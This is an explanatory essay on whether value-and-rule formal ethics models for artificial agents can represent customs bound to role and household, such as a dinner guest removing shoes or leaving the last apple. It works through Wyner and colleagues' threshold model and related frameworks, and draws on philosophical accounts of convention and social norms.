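# Can rule-based formal ethics for artificial agents represent everyday norms of role and convention?

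## The question, and four things expected of a guest

Formal ethics for artificial agents is the attempt to write down, in a language a computer can process, what an agent values and which acts it may choose. Many models in this field judge an act by the state of the world it brings about. Many everyday norms fit that scheme badly because they bind a person through role and local custom, so an act that offends in one house can go unnoticed in another. The question is whether models built from values and rules can represent such norms, and if so in what sense.

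The conduct of a dinner guest provides simple test cases. In many homes, the host expects a guest to take off their shoes if the household does, leave the last apple in the bowl, keep out of the fridge unless invited, and offer to wash up, although the host usually declines at first. None of this is law, and a breach rarely injures anyone. Each norm also varies with role, place or relationship, and most adults adjust without much thought but would struggle to write down how.

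### How the four norms vary

In Turkey, a guest who keeps their shoes on commits a serious faux pas, and the host offers slippers. In Italy, visitors usually keep their shoes on as a sign of respect. Customs also differ between houses in the same country. CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home* reports a May 2023 survey of 1,181 American adults. Nearly two in three take their shoes off at home, but two thirds of those people don't ask their guests to. In a February 2022 YouGov poll, 55% of Americans said that as guests they do whatever the host prefers, and 59% said that as hosts they want guests to do whatever is most comfortable for them. A guest who follows the rule "do as the host prefers" may well find that the host leaves the choice to them, in which case the rule gives no answer.

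The apple example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who used it in 1993 to challenge a standard assumption about rational choice. In the version quoted in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), a diner who sees one apple left takes nothing, out of decency, but could have politely taken one if there had been two. A person's role at the table also matters. The Jerusalem Post describes homes in which the mother is the first to refuse the last bite, the father may take it, and a guest sometimes has to accept it as a social obligation. In Spain the last piece on a shared plate is called *la de la vergüenza*, "the shameful one". According to The Local's *Why do Spaniards find it shameful to eat the last piece* (2021), friends egg one another on to eat it, or leave it until the waiter takes it away. The shame is mostly a joke there, but *Food waste in group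 dining* (2026) identifies anticipated shame, together with a wish to avoid conflict, as the main reason guests at catered events leave the last item. The study proposes that organisers tell guests nobody will think badly of them for finishing the plate, and if that works, an announcement can suspend the norm for an evening.

Whether a guest may open the fridge depends on how close the guest and host are. Apartment Therapy's *Hands Off* lists the fridge among the things in someone else's home that are off limits unless the guest asks or the host invites. A close friend needs no invitation. The communication scholar Glenn Sparks and his co-author Will Miller call this freedom "refrigerator rights", and Purdue News' *Purdue professor offers food for thought in 'Refrigerator Rights'* (2002) reports their view that the fridge is a gauge of a relationship. Sparks told Neubert (2015), in *Communication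 experts*, that fewer people now feel comfortable enough with each other to visit and take a drink or a snack. No one tells an acquaintance when these rights begin, but a guest who misjudges the time by a few months has still made a mistake.

Guests and hosts both half expect that a guest will offer to wash up and that the host will refuse. One reader told the etiquette columnist Miss Manners that they welcomed such offers at informal dinners and turned them down, but sensed that other hosts silently expected guests to clear the table and load the dishwasher. Miss Manners replied that hosts should not expect the offer, though it may be considerate at an informal supper if enough people stay at the table to keep a conversation going. An etiquette column from the radio station WFAE advises guests to accept a refusal without argument.

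In other places, a first "no" need not be final. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) studies taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people refuse offers that they may later accept. In one of its scenarios, a boss in an Iranian office offers an employee coffee, and the employee should decline before accepting. In another, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who could seem disrespectful by declining.

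### The formal ethical agent

A formal ethical agent is an artificial agent that chooses its acts by an explicit, machine-readable statement of values, rules or both. It describes the world in propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a state of the world, such as "the guest's shoes are on". Its value profile lists its values, such as cleanliness, privacy or hospitality, each with a number for how much it matters to that agent. An act changes which propositions are true, and consequence rules permit or exclude the act according to those changes.

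Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, built an agent from parts like these. Their model defines which acts are acceptable to an agent given its own values, and they say they don't plan to build a "moral machine" that would find the best moral position. An agent could therefore have coherent values and still be a very bad guest.

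Designers like to have all this written out so that people can inspect it. If the agent walks across the carpet in muddy boots, someone can look up which value was set too low, or which proposition nobody included, and change that one line. Wyner and colleagues also want a family of such models with different settings, so that researchers can explore rival ethical theories by computation.

Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so programmers should think about which ones. The field took shape in the mid-2000s, with a workshop paper on its theoretical foundations in 2004 and a first symposium in 2005. Formal ethical agents are examples of what James Moor, a philosopher of computing, called "explicit ethical agents", which process a situation and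 work out an ethical decision. He distinguished these from machines that merely have ethical effects or have safe behaviour built in.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that training on internet-scale text, and then on instructions and human feedback, gave large language models a good deal of moral reasoning that nobody had programmed. This overturned the belief, held by many researchers until recently, that a machine could acquire moral understanding only through a hand-coded moral theory, values learned from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Researchers still work on explicit models. Morgan and Wyner (2026), for instance, give a logical account of how an agent's values can affect its choice of goals, where a goal is again a proposition about the world.

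### Practice, convention, norm, principle, role

The guest's case requires distinguishing several kinds of rule that people conflate in ordinary speech. A practice is what a particular household, group or society does and expects. It is a social fact and can change. A convention is a regularity of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity would have served as well. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) uses walking on the right-hand side of the pavement as its standard example, since the right has no advantage over the left except that everyone else is walking there.

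A social norm is a requirement that enough members of a group accept and hold one another to. Breaching one draws disapproval, such as a raised eyebrow or no second invitation, whereas someone who ignores a mere convention bumps into people. A convention can become a social norm. Mellema and colleagues imagine people who keep to the right even on an empty street at night, because they have come to see it as proper.

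A moral principle, by contrast, is a requirement that people take to be valid whether or not any group accepts it. The norm about the fridge combines the two. Many people would say that respect for another person's property and privacy is required everywhere. But it is local practice that lets a guest run the kitchen tap without asking and not open the fridge, and people couldn't work that out by thinking about property.

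Lastly, a social role is a position, such as guest or host, that brings its own duties and permissions. Tonight's guest should offer to wash up, and the host may leave the dishes until morning. When they meet next month at the guest's house, they swap these duties and permissions, even if neither person's character or values have changed.

### Three senses of "capture"

Someone who asks whether a formalism can capture a norm may be asking about verdicts, about grounds or about discovery.

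A formalism gives the right verdicts over a range of situations if it permits the acts that the norm permits and excludes those that the norm excludes. An outsider can check this without examining the formalism's inner workings, by drawing up cases and comparing answers. The check is more informative when the cases cover a wider range of situations.

The ground of a norm is the fact or principle that explains why it binds, as distinct from what it requires. A formalism gets the ground right if it reaches its verdict because of that fact or principle, rather than because of something that happens to accompany it. In a paper in *Nature*, the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others draw the same distinction for language models. They separate moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally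 relevant considerations. May describes one possible test for competence in UAB Reporter (2026), which is to vary both the features of a case that should matter and those that should not, and see which change the answer. For example, a lie to one's spouse can be excused because it is for a surprise party, but not because it is Monday.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry behind such tests as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also warn that existing evaluations may fail to assess the reasoning that matters. Zhu and Lazar think the pessimists have overstated their evidence. They asked three frontier models to list the considerations that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and the lists captured 84% to 89% of what philosophers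 had listed, while the same models' free-form answers scored roughly 70%. This is good evidence that the models can identify the relevant considerations, but it doesn't show which consideration produced a given verdict. A formal ethical agent's verdicts are easier to trace, since anyone can read off which rule excluded an act, but that rule may have nothing to do with why the norm binds.

Discovery concerns norms that nobody has stated to the agent. People vary in how well they do this. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 scenarios to 33 participants, eleven in each of three groups. When taarof was called for, native Persian speakers gave the expected response 81.8% of the time, heritage speakers 60.0%, and people with no Iranian background 42.3%. When directness was appropriate, the gap was far smaller, with native speakers at 90.9% and non-Iranians at 81.8%. The groups are very small, but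 the pattern fits Gohari Sadr and colleagues' explanation that Persian speakers learn taarof through years of immersion and social feedback rather than formal instruction, which also makes it hard to encode as explicit rules.

The shoes case shows how an agent can reach the right verdicts without representing the norm in the other two senses. Suppose a designer builds a simulated dinner guest and gives cleanliness a high number in its value profile. The proposition "street shoes are on indoors" scores badly for cleanliness, and a consequence rule excludes any act that makes a badly scoring proposition true. The simulated guest therefore takes off its shoes at every house where guests are expected to, and a tester who visited only those houses would find nothing to correct.

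However, the simulated guest takes its shoes off for the wrong reason. It does so to protect the floor, whereas the norm binds a guest because this household takes its shoes off. The household may have adopted the custom to protect the floor too, but it isn't up to a guest to reconsider the custom. If the simulated guest wore new shoes that had never touched a street, the rule would let it keep them on, even though the hosts expected it to take them off. If the dinner were in a home in Italy where everyone else kept their shoes on, the rule would still make the guest take its shoes off.

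Both verdicts are wrong, so one might reply that the agent was only ever right over a narrow range of cases. A designer can widen that range, without giving the agent the reason for its verdicts, by supplying a list of addresses marked "on" or "off". If the list is accurate, the agent behaves correctly at every address on it, whether the shoes are old or new and whether the house is in Ankara or Milan. But when a family gives up its custom, the entry and the agent's behaviour stay the same until somebody edits the file. A rule that depends on whether the proposition "this household takes its shoes off" is true comes closer to capturing the reason, because its verdict changes whenever the truth of that proposition changes.

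Even then, someone has to supply the proposition. Suppose the agent arrives at a house that is not on any list and sees a row of shoes inside the door, a basket of slippers beside it, and a host in socks. A human visitor who had never heard of the custom could probably guess it from these clues. The agent may register all three facts as true propositions and still walk in with its shoes on, because nobody has given it a rule that connects a row of shoes with taking off its own.

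## How an agent with propositional values and consequence rules decides

The simulated guest who took its shoes off to protect the floor had a value and a rule, but no numbers yet. The model by Wyner and colleagues adds them, and it is small enough to work through by hand. It has two tables of weights, a test that compares them, and a list of acts, some of which the test eliminates. Working through the shoes example shows where the model leaves out the household's custom.

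### Thresholds, scores and a filter

The first table is the value profile, whose weights come from a finite scale from low to high. The second gives each proposition a weight under each value. This weight represents how the agent judges a particular state of affairs, such as how it rates "the bedroom door is open" on privacy.

The weight in the profile works as a threshold. T(v) is the threshold on value v, and S(v, p) is the score the agent gives proposition p under v. The agent accepts p unless S(v, p) < T(v) for some value v. Wyner and colleagues call the set of accepted propositions propBaseClean, shortened here to "the clean set".

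In the paper's coffee example, an agent with a low threshold on taste drinks both good and bad coffee, while an agent with a high threshold refuses the bad coffee. Raising a threshold makes the agent fussier, so the clean set can shrink but not grow.

A proposition has to reach the threshold on every value, so a high score on one value cannot make up for a low score on another. Utilitarian systems, by contrast, look for the act with the greatest total benefit. Wyner and colleagues describe the ethics of their model as satisficing (the agent settles for consequences that are good enough), pluralistic (it has several values that do not reduce to one), act-based (it judges each act singly) and preferential (it goes by its own values). A guest of this kind consults its own respect for the host, and considers what the host wants only if a designer writes that in.

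An agent need not have a view on everything, so an extra weight, "?", covers cases where a score is indeterminate or irrelevant. This weight has no position on the scale, and any comparison involving it counts as false. If S(v, p) is "?", then S(v, p) < T(v) is false, so p passes on that value. A proposition that nobody has scored under any value passes altogether.

This mark is convenient for the many propositions that have nothing to do with a given value. But it also covers propositions whose bearing on the value is unclear, and the agent treats both kinds the same way. If it has no scores for "the guest has taken the last apple", it may take the apple. A person in an unfamiliar house would more likely wait to see what others do.

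### Four propositions

The paper's example has one agent, two values (P and Q) and four propositions. The threshold is 2 for P and 1 for Q.

| Proposition | Score on P (threshold 2) | Score on Q (threshold 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 2 | fails on P |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| p3 | 2 | 3 | passes |
| p4 | 3 | 1 | passes |

The proposition p1 fails because it scores 1 where the minimum is 2, and its higher-than-required score on Q does not make up for this. The proposition p4 passes, with a score on Q that exactly meets the minimum.

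The paper's sentence introducing the thresholds mistakenly describes the agent as demanding on Q and less so on P, although Q has the lower threshold, 1. Swapping the thresholds to fit that sentence would make p1 pass and p4 fail. In the definition, the table of results and the paper's program, written in the logic programming language Prolog, a higher threshold is stricter.

Different scores can produce the same clean set. If p1 scored 3 on Q, or p2 scored 3 on both values, the agent would still accept only p2, p3 and p4. Wyner and colleagues point out that two agents may agree on every proposition but have different profiles. An observer who knows only what an agent accepts therefore cannot infer the values behind it, and would need to know those values to tell whether a guest is acting from good manners or from a dislike of dirty floors.

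### From propositions to acts

For acts, Wyner and colleagues borrow STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. In STRIPS, a state of the world is the set of propositions that are true in it. An act is a quadruple ⟨x, y, z, t⟩ of sets of propositions:

- x contains what must be true before the agent can perform the act;
- y contains what must be false;
- z contains what the act makes true;
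- t contains what the act makes false.

Anything not listed among an act's effects stays as it was. Planning researchers call this inertia. A plan is a series of acts that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds.

The model's ethical addition is a consequence rule, which allows an act only if every proposition in z belongs to the clean set. A goal has to pass the same test, so the agent cannot aim at a state of affairs that its own values exclude.

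In the planning example, p1 and p2 are true at the start, and the agent wants p4 to be true. It has three acts. O1 needs p1 and p2, makes p3 true and makes p1 false. O2 needs only p2 and makes p3 true. O3 needs p3 and makes p4 true. The agent can reach its goal by O1 and then O3, which leaves p2, p3 and p4 true. O2 and then O3 also reaches the goal, but it leaves all four propositions true, including p1, and so fails the value test.

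The rule excludes neither plan, because neither O2 nor O3 makes p1 true. p1 was already true and stays true to the end by inertia. The rule does exclude a variant of O3 that makes both p1 and p4 true. The Prolog program therefore finds two plans, with or without that variant in the list of acts.

Wyner and colleagues call it a "liberal" option to leave unacceptable propositions in place if they were already true before the act. They also define a stricter kind of act, which must make false any unacceptable proposition among its preconditions. O1 qualifies because it needs p1 and then makes it false, and it would not qualify if it left p1 true. O2 qualifies only because p1 is not among its preconditions, so the stricter rule also permits the plan that ends with p1 still true. They acknowledge that stricter acts may remove only some of the unacceptable propositions.

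The filter determines which acts are open to the agent. The model has no procedure for choosing between acts that pass, or for picking the least bad act when every act fails. Wyner and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

### The shoes in numbers

In this example, the guest has two values, respect for the host with a threshold of 2 and comfort with a threshold of 1, and the two propositions have the following scores.

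| Proposition | Respect for host (threshold 2) | Comfort (threshold 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoes on | 1 | 2 | fails on respect |
| shoes off | 2 | 1 | passes |

This looks right in a house where everyone takes their shoes off. The guest may take its shoes off, and it may not then put them on again in the hall.

However, the guest arrives with its shoes on. If "walk in" changes only the guest's location, it does not make "shoes on" true. That proposition was already true and stays true by inertia, so the guest ends up indoors in its shoes. The stricter kind of act would not prevent this either, unless the designer made wearing shoes a precondition of walking in, which it clearly isn't. A better solution is to have the two propositions mean "shoes on indoors" and "shoes off indoors", and to split walking in into two acts, one for each. Walking in with shoes on then makes an unacceptable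 proposition true, so the guest has to take its shoes off before entering.

The next dinner is in an Italian house where everyone keeps their shoes on, so the verdict should reverse. But the agent's score for "shoes on" under respect is still 1. The scoring function takes only an agent, a value and a proposition, and returns a single weight. The thresholds depend only on the agent and the value. Neither takes the household as an input, so the clean set is the same in both houses.

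No choice of numbers solves this problem. If "shoes on" is outside the clean set, the guest takes off its shoes in Italy, and if it is inside, nothing stops the guest from wearing its boots into the first house. A designer could let both propositions pass. The agent would then always be allowed to do the polite thing, but it would also be allowed to do the rude thing in either house.

Adding a value for fitting in would not solve the problem. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values includes both conformity and tradition, and Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, found many references to that list among the 57 articles they examined. But the agent's table has only one cell for the score of "shoes on" under conformity, and that score should be low in the first house and high in the second.

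### Three repairs and what each costs

A designer can stay closest to the original model by changing the propositions. "Shoes on" becomes two propositions, "shoes on in a house where people take them off", which scores 1 for respect, and "shoes on in a house where people keep them on", which scores 2. "Shoes off" splits in the same way, and the model then gives the right verdict in both houses. Wyner and colleagues' definitions permit this, since they leave open whether a proposition is simple, complex or a string of characters.

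Writing the custom into the propositions makes the table longer. Each further yes-or-no fact on which the custom depends doubles the number of versions. Suppose it also matters whether the host has said "oh, keep them on", and whether the guest is staying for only a minute. Then "shoes on" and "shoes off" have eight versions each, and with two values they need 32 scores instead of four. The number of acts grows too, because walking in has to make a different proposition true in each kind of house. And if the propositions are only strings, nothing in the model links "shoes on in a shoes-off house" to "this is a shoes-off house", so the designer has to write that link into every act by hand.

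Changing the guest's profile instead of the scores looks simpler, but it gives the right verdicts for an absurd reason. For the Italian house, the threshold would be 1 for respect and 2 for comfort. "Shoes on" scores 1 for respect and 2 for comfort, so it passes. "Shoes off" scores 2 and 1, so it fails on comfort. The guest then keeps its shoes on in Italy because it now cares less about respecting its host and more about its own comfort. The change also affects the guest's other decisions. If "the fridge is open without an invitation" scores 1 for respect and 2 for comfort, the guest leaves the fridge closed at the first dinner but may open it at the second.

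Changing the scores instead of the thresholds avoids the spill-over, but each house then needs its own score table. This amounts to having a separate agent for each house, and someone has to select the right one when the guest arrives. Most of what we would call the guest's tact lies in that selection, which happens outside the model.

The remaining repair is to add a condition. STRIPS already allows conditions in x and y, so the designer can introduce the proposition "this house takes its shoes off" and require it to be false before the guest can walk in with shoes on, and true before the guest can walk in without them. "Shoes on" must now also pass the filter, or the guest could never wear shoes anywhere, so the designer has to raise its score for respect to 2. The verdict then depends only on the preconditions, not on the values.

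A precondition in STRIPS also marks what an agent is able to do. For this guest, walking in with shoes on is as impossible as walking through a locked door, so it would take them off first even if someone were choking in the living room. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue against building norms into agents in this way. People can break legal and moral norms, and sometimes should, whereas a restriction that an agent cannot break resembles a rule of a game. Their objection also applies to the value filter, which removes acts outright. Unlike the precondition, though, the filter at least leaves a record of which value fell short.

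The designer could instead put the condition into the filter by giving the scoring function a fourth input for the household. This is a step towards rules that mention households and roles directly, and it makes the verdict depend on the fact that grounds the norm. The agent would then have a separate clean set for each kind of household. The definitions of goals and acts all refer to a single clean set, so the designer would have to specify which set each definition uses.

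### Private and static profiles

Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strict filter for formal convenience, and they mention more lenient versions in other work. They also assume that the weights are static (the agent assigns them all at once) and private (no other agent can inspect them). These assumptions are reasonable for a model that is not meant to be a moral machine.

Static weights and private profiles are awkward for a guest. The weights go out of date when a family gives up its custom. Privacy causes a different difficulty, because people share customs. The paper suggests that two agents can cooperate if the propositions in the states they pass through belong to both clean sets. A guest and a host whose clean sets both contain "shoes off" could then cooperate, but with private profiles neither could find this out. Even if they could, the overlap would only show that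 two individuals happen to accept the same thing. A household in which nobody minds bare feet may still have no custom of taking shoes off.

In their later review, Morgan and Wyner found that authors who define values mostly treat them as abstract principles that guide behaviour, and that it is often unclear whether agents in this literature have goals. An agent may represent a target and plan towards it, perhaps accepting a worse step now for a better result later. Or it may make each choice in line with its values and reach a good state by accident. With respect to the custom, the guest in its socks is an agent of the second kind, because fitting in with the household is not one of its goals.

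### Three related models

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, give their agent beliefs, desires, values and moral rules. A moral rule consists of a situation, an act or value, and a verdict. One of their examples is that if the other agent is a liar, honesty is "quite good". The rule "if this house takes its shoes off, walking in with shoes on is bad" fits this pattern unchanged. Their definition of morals also explicitly allows rules specific to a place or community. The agent has higher-level ethical principles as well, which combine what is possible, what the agent desires and what is moral under its rules. It ranks these principles and uses the ranking to settle conflicts.

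In the demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood wants to steal from the rich and court Marian, and his moral rule favours generosity to the poor. He believes that only Paul is poor, so the program selects giving to Paul as the rightful act. Robin Hood judges Little John's gift to Peter unethical, but he judges it ethical when he uses Little John's beliefs instead of his own, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. A guest built on this model could therefore forgive another guest's muddy boots on learning that the other guest had mistaken what kind of house it was. An agent can also judge another by the duties of the other's role, as when someone judges a physician by the medical code.

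Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, object that Cointe and colleagues do not explain in detail how to determine whether an act is right, fair or moral. They formalise three ethical theories and compare the verdicts. In one test case, a bystander can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a fat man onto the track. The utilitarian framework permits the push, because five people alive is better than one. The deontological framework, which covers only the nature of the decision, forbids the push and permits doing nothing. The doctrine of double effect forbids bad decisions, harm used as a means, and harm out of proportion to the good. It rules out the push on the first two grounds and doing nothing on the third.

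The shoes problem also arises in the deontological framework, where a function classes each decision as good, neutral or bad. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that the right classification may depend on context, since reporting a criminal is different from reporting someone in 1945, but the function cannot take context into account because its only input is the decision. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, in which Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier present an earlier version of the model, gives the same example and does not explain how the function works.

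The utilitarian framework is better suited to these norms. The functions that sort facts into positive and negative take the whole state of the world as input, so "shoes on" could count as negative in a house where people take their shoes off and as positive elsewhere. In practice, another modelling choice gets in the way. To keep the description of a dilemma manageable, it includes only facts that the agent's decision changes. A guest's decision about shoes does not change the custom of the house, so the description would omit the one fact that determines the verdict.

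Bonnemains and colleagues write that the values they assign depend on society and context. They consider it a merit of formal methods that one can see more precisely where such human judgements enter the model. The shoes example supports this, because one can trace the failure to a single function that lacks an input.

In 2007, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon instead attached values to the transitions between states. In the formal definition that Bench-Capon and Modgil set out, each transition results from a joint action, which consists of what every agent does at that moment. A valuation function labels each transition according to whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. The agent uses these labels to construct arguments for and against its possible actions, and it resolves conflicts between the arguments by ranking its values.

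Bench-Capon and Modgil use a single diagram of this kind for two stories, the fable of the ant and the grasshopper and the parable of the prodigal son. In summer an agent can work or play. In winter an agent that played has no food and must ask for some from one that worked. The ant refuses and the father gives, although both have the same moves available. Bench-Capon and Modgil attribute the different choices to how the ant and the father rank values. Refusing serves justice and giving serves mercy, and the father puts mercy first.

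This model handles the two dinners well. If the custom of the house is part of the state, wearing shoes into the Turkish house and wearing them into the Italian one are different transitions, and the designer can label the first as demoting respect and the second as promoting it. Joint actions also suit the washing-up, where much depends on how the host answers the guest's offer. A label can also depend on the act itself, apart from the states before and after it, which is useful for norms about how one takes an apple.

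Wyner and colleagues criticise the approach because it attaches values to whole states, so one cannot tell which proposition is responsible when a transition promotes a value. This is a drawback for someone who wants to inspect the agent and correct one line. In the shoes case, however, the discourtesy comes from the combination of these shoes with this house, and a model that scores propositions one at a time can represent it only by treating the combination as a new proposition. Their other complaint, that the approach cannot easily express when a value has reached a sufficient level, seems stronger. Beer promotes happiness until the drinker has had enough to cause a hangover, and a guest who offers to wash up is considerate the first time but a nuisance by the eighth.

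Labelling transitions is also laborious. Ten yes-or-no propositions allow for up to 1,024 states, and every possible move between them needs a label for each value. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) assigns this kind of work to the designer. On his account, the ethical approach belongs to the people who build the agent, and an agent that follows rules does not discover them. Designers do this work in the other models too, even those that make some provision for the agent to find things out. Cointe and colleagues, for example, define a function that turns the state of the world into beliefs. It would have to turn a row of shoes inside the door into the belief that people take their shoes off in this house. Their program does not implement the function, and they enter Robin Hood's beliefs by hand.

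## Convention, social norm and moral principle

An artificial guest built on Cointe and colleagues' model would need the belief "People take their shoes off in this house", which can mean at least three things. The residents may simply happen to take their shoes off. Each may do so because the others do. Or they may think that everyone in the house must, in which case they would have grounds to criticize a guest who doesn't. Philosophers have defined these possibilities fairly precisely, and psychologists have tried to measure whether people distinguish them from morality.

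### Lewis's definition

Most philosophers who write about convention start from David Lewis's account. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls it arguably still the received view and illustrates it with greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. Any of these works, but a group has to settle on one.

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) begins with coordination problems. In these, several people must each choose an act, the outcome depends on everyone's choices, and more than one combination of choices is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could have done better by acting differently alone. If a telephone call drops, the two callers want one to ring back and the other to wait, but hardly care who does which. In another of Lewis's examples, party guests don't much mind what they wear, but anyone would be embarrassed to stand out from all the rest, so each puts on a tuxedo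 or a clown suit depending on what they expect the others to wear.

Lewis's definition, which Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, quote in full, concerns a regularity R in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation. R is a convention if five conditions hold in almost every instance, and if this is common knowledge in the group (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on):

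1. nearly all members of the group follow R;
2. nearly all of them expect the rest to follow it;
3. their preferences about the possible combinations of acts are mostly much alike;
4. given that nearly everyone follows R, nearly everyone wants each remaining person to follow it too;
5. there is an alternative, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R, and the same preference would hold for R′ if nearly everyone followed that instead.

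Driving on the left in Australia is clearly a convention. Drivers keep left and expect each other to do so. They all want to avoid head-on collisions and care little which side they use. When the others keep left, each driver wants the next one to keep left too, and if the others kept right, each would want the next one to keep right. Everyone also eats, sleeps and breathes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that these are not conventions. No alternative to breathing would work as well, even if enough people adopted it.

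Oxford dons pass the port to the left. Everybody gets a turn as long as the decanter keeps moving in one direction, so passing it to the right would work equally well. A don who reverses it sends it back to people who have just filled their glasses. If the dons mainly want the port to reach everyone, all five of Lewis's conditions hold. But much less is at stake than on the road, so the fourth condition could easily fail. A don who wants no more port may not care which way the next person passes the decanter, and may still think that passing it to the right is wrong. Lewis's conditions don't capture that judgment, because they cover only what people do, expect and prefer.

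Critics have relaxed several of Lewis's conditions. Millikan thinks a convention doesn't require near-universal conformity, and French friends do sometimes greet each other without a kiss. Gilbert denies that a convention needs an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Miller drops the requirement that people have the same preferences, and one of Lewis's own payoff tables already supports dropping it. In that table, two people want to meet. The first gets 1.5 from meeting at one place and 1 from meeting at another, while the second gets the reverse. Meeting at either place is still an equilibrium, because each person would rather meet at the place they like less than not meet at all. Similarly, a household can have a shoes-off convention even if one member hates cold floors.

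Southwood and Eriksson keep a weaker core account of convention, in which people generally behave in the conventional way, expect others to, and want to if others do. An alternative must also have been available, and these attitudes must partly explain the behaviour.

### Conventions without norms, and norms without conventions

Lewis thought that every convention was also a socially enforced norm, because if I fail to do what others want and reasonably expect of me, they will be surprised and think badly of me. Southwood and Eriksson reply with the example of friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon, though another inn or time would have suited them as well. These friends have a convention without a norm. If it became a norm, it would collapse, because they loathe obligations and would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone thought they had to come. Such friends are unusual,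 but Southwood and Eriksson argue that even driving on the left could survive among people who believed that nobody had any obligations. This seems right, since such people would still want to stay alive.

A norm, by contrast, depends on enough people accepting a requirement. Southwood and Eriksson follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of acceptance, in which someone who accepts a requirement treats it as a standard, criticises people who fall short of it, and regards such criticism as legitimate, even when it is directed at them. People can accept a requirement without complying with it. Southwood and Eriksson imagine that Moldovans accept, and know that other Moldovans accept, that nobody may urinate in a public swimming pool. Most of them do it anyway, although they would be shocked to catch anyone doing it. The requirement is clearly a norm, but it is not a convention because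 Moldovans do not regularly follow it.

Suppose most guests look inside their host's bathroom cabinet. They would still be mortified if the host walked in, and would think less of another guest they caught looking. The norm against looking survives because guests break it in private. An agent that knew only how often guests open cabinets would wrongly conclude that looking is acceptable.

Social norms have to do with what is customary, so one might object that a rule most people break is hardly a *social* norm. Southwood and Eriksson accept the link with custom but place it in people's beliefs. People who accept a social norm must believe that a practice exists and treat it as part of the justification for the norm, but they can be wrong about the practice. This defence works best for private acts. Southwood and Eriksson concede that dons could hardly all be mistaken about the port, and that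 the norm requiring "vous" would not last long if the French began calling strangers "tu" in large numbers. Shoes in a hallway are as visible as a decanter, so the shoes norm probably also needs a good deal of compliance to survive in practice.

Norms also differ from conventions in that people can accept a norm while wanting everyone to break it. Every Australian might secretly want the whole beach to go naked and still think that nobody may. Similarly, when a guest offers to wash up, often both guest and host would rather the guest stayed in the chair, but both think that the guest ought to offer.

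For Southwood and Eriksson, conventions serve to coordinate behaviour, whereas norms make people accountable to one another. People who accept a norm recognise each other's right to demand something, for instance that nobody leaves dirty coffee cups in the office kitchen. Norms also let people express what they value. Mourners wear black to treat death as a serious matter, and a guest who offers to wash up shows that they don't take the host's work for granted. It is hard to see what such an offer coordinates. A group may recognise a right to demand something even if nobody is actually obliged to comply, and Southwood and Eriksson grant that some norms are unjust or stupid.

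Their discussion of tax is useful for writing rules for a guest. Many people accept that they must pay their taxes if, and only if, others generally pay theirs. If everyone stops paying, nobody breaks this norm, which still exists but no longer requires anything. "Take your shoes off if the household does" has the same form. If a family gives up its custom, the guest's norm stays the same but no longer requires the guest to take their shoes off. The family's own norm, "shoes off in here", disappears once they no longer accept it. A designer could therefore write the guest's norm into an agent once, and the agent would only have to check whether the household takes its shoes off.

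### The moral/conventional task

The developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg held that young children see all rules as much the same, as things adults impose. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted this, and from the 1970s he and his colleagues tested it with what became known as the moral/conventional task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a child a short story in which, say, one child hits another, or someone comes to school in pyjamas. The experimenter then asks:

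- whether the act was wrong;
- whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher or principal allowed it;
- whether it would be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time;
- why it was wrong.

The researchers count the judgement as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong whatever the authorities say, in other places as well, and as conventional if the child thinks it is wrong only because of a local rule. They expect children to justify moral judgements by harm, justice or rights, and conventional ones by custom, authority, punishment or the smooth running of the group.

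Most children gave the expected answers by age four, which clearly contradicted Piaget's and Kohlberg's views. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris recounts Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it hurts people. But the boy thought children could go naked on warm days if they wanted to and the school had no rule against it.

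It is less clear that the answers identify moral judgements. Turiel took the criteria of independence from authority and generality from philosophers, who had never agreed that these were the marks of morality. In the fridge example, the guest may open the fridge if the host says "help yourself", so the rule is conventional by the second question. But many people, asked why a guest shouldn't open it uninvited, would mention privacy or property, which are rights, so the answer to the last question is moral. The two results conflict because the host is both an authority who can suspend a rule of the house and the fridge's owner, who can waive a right.

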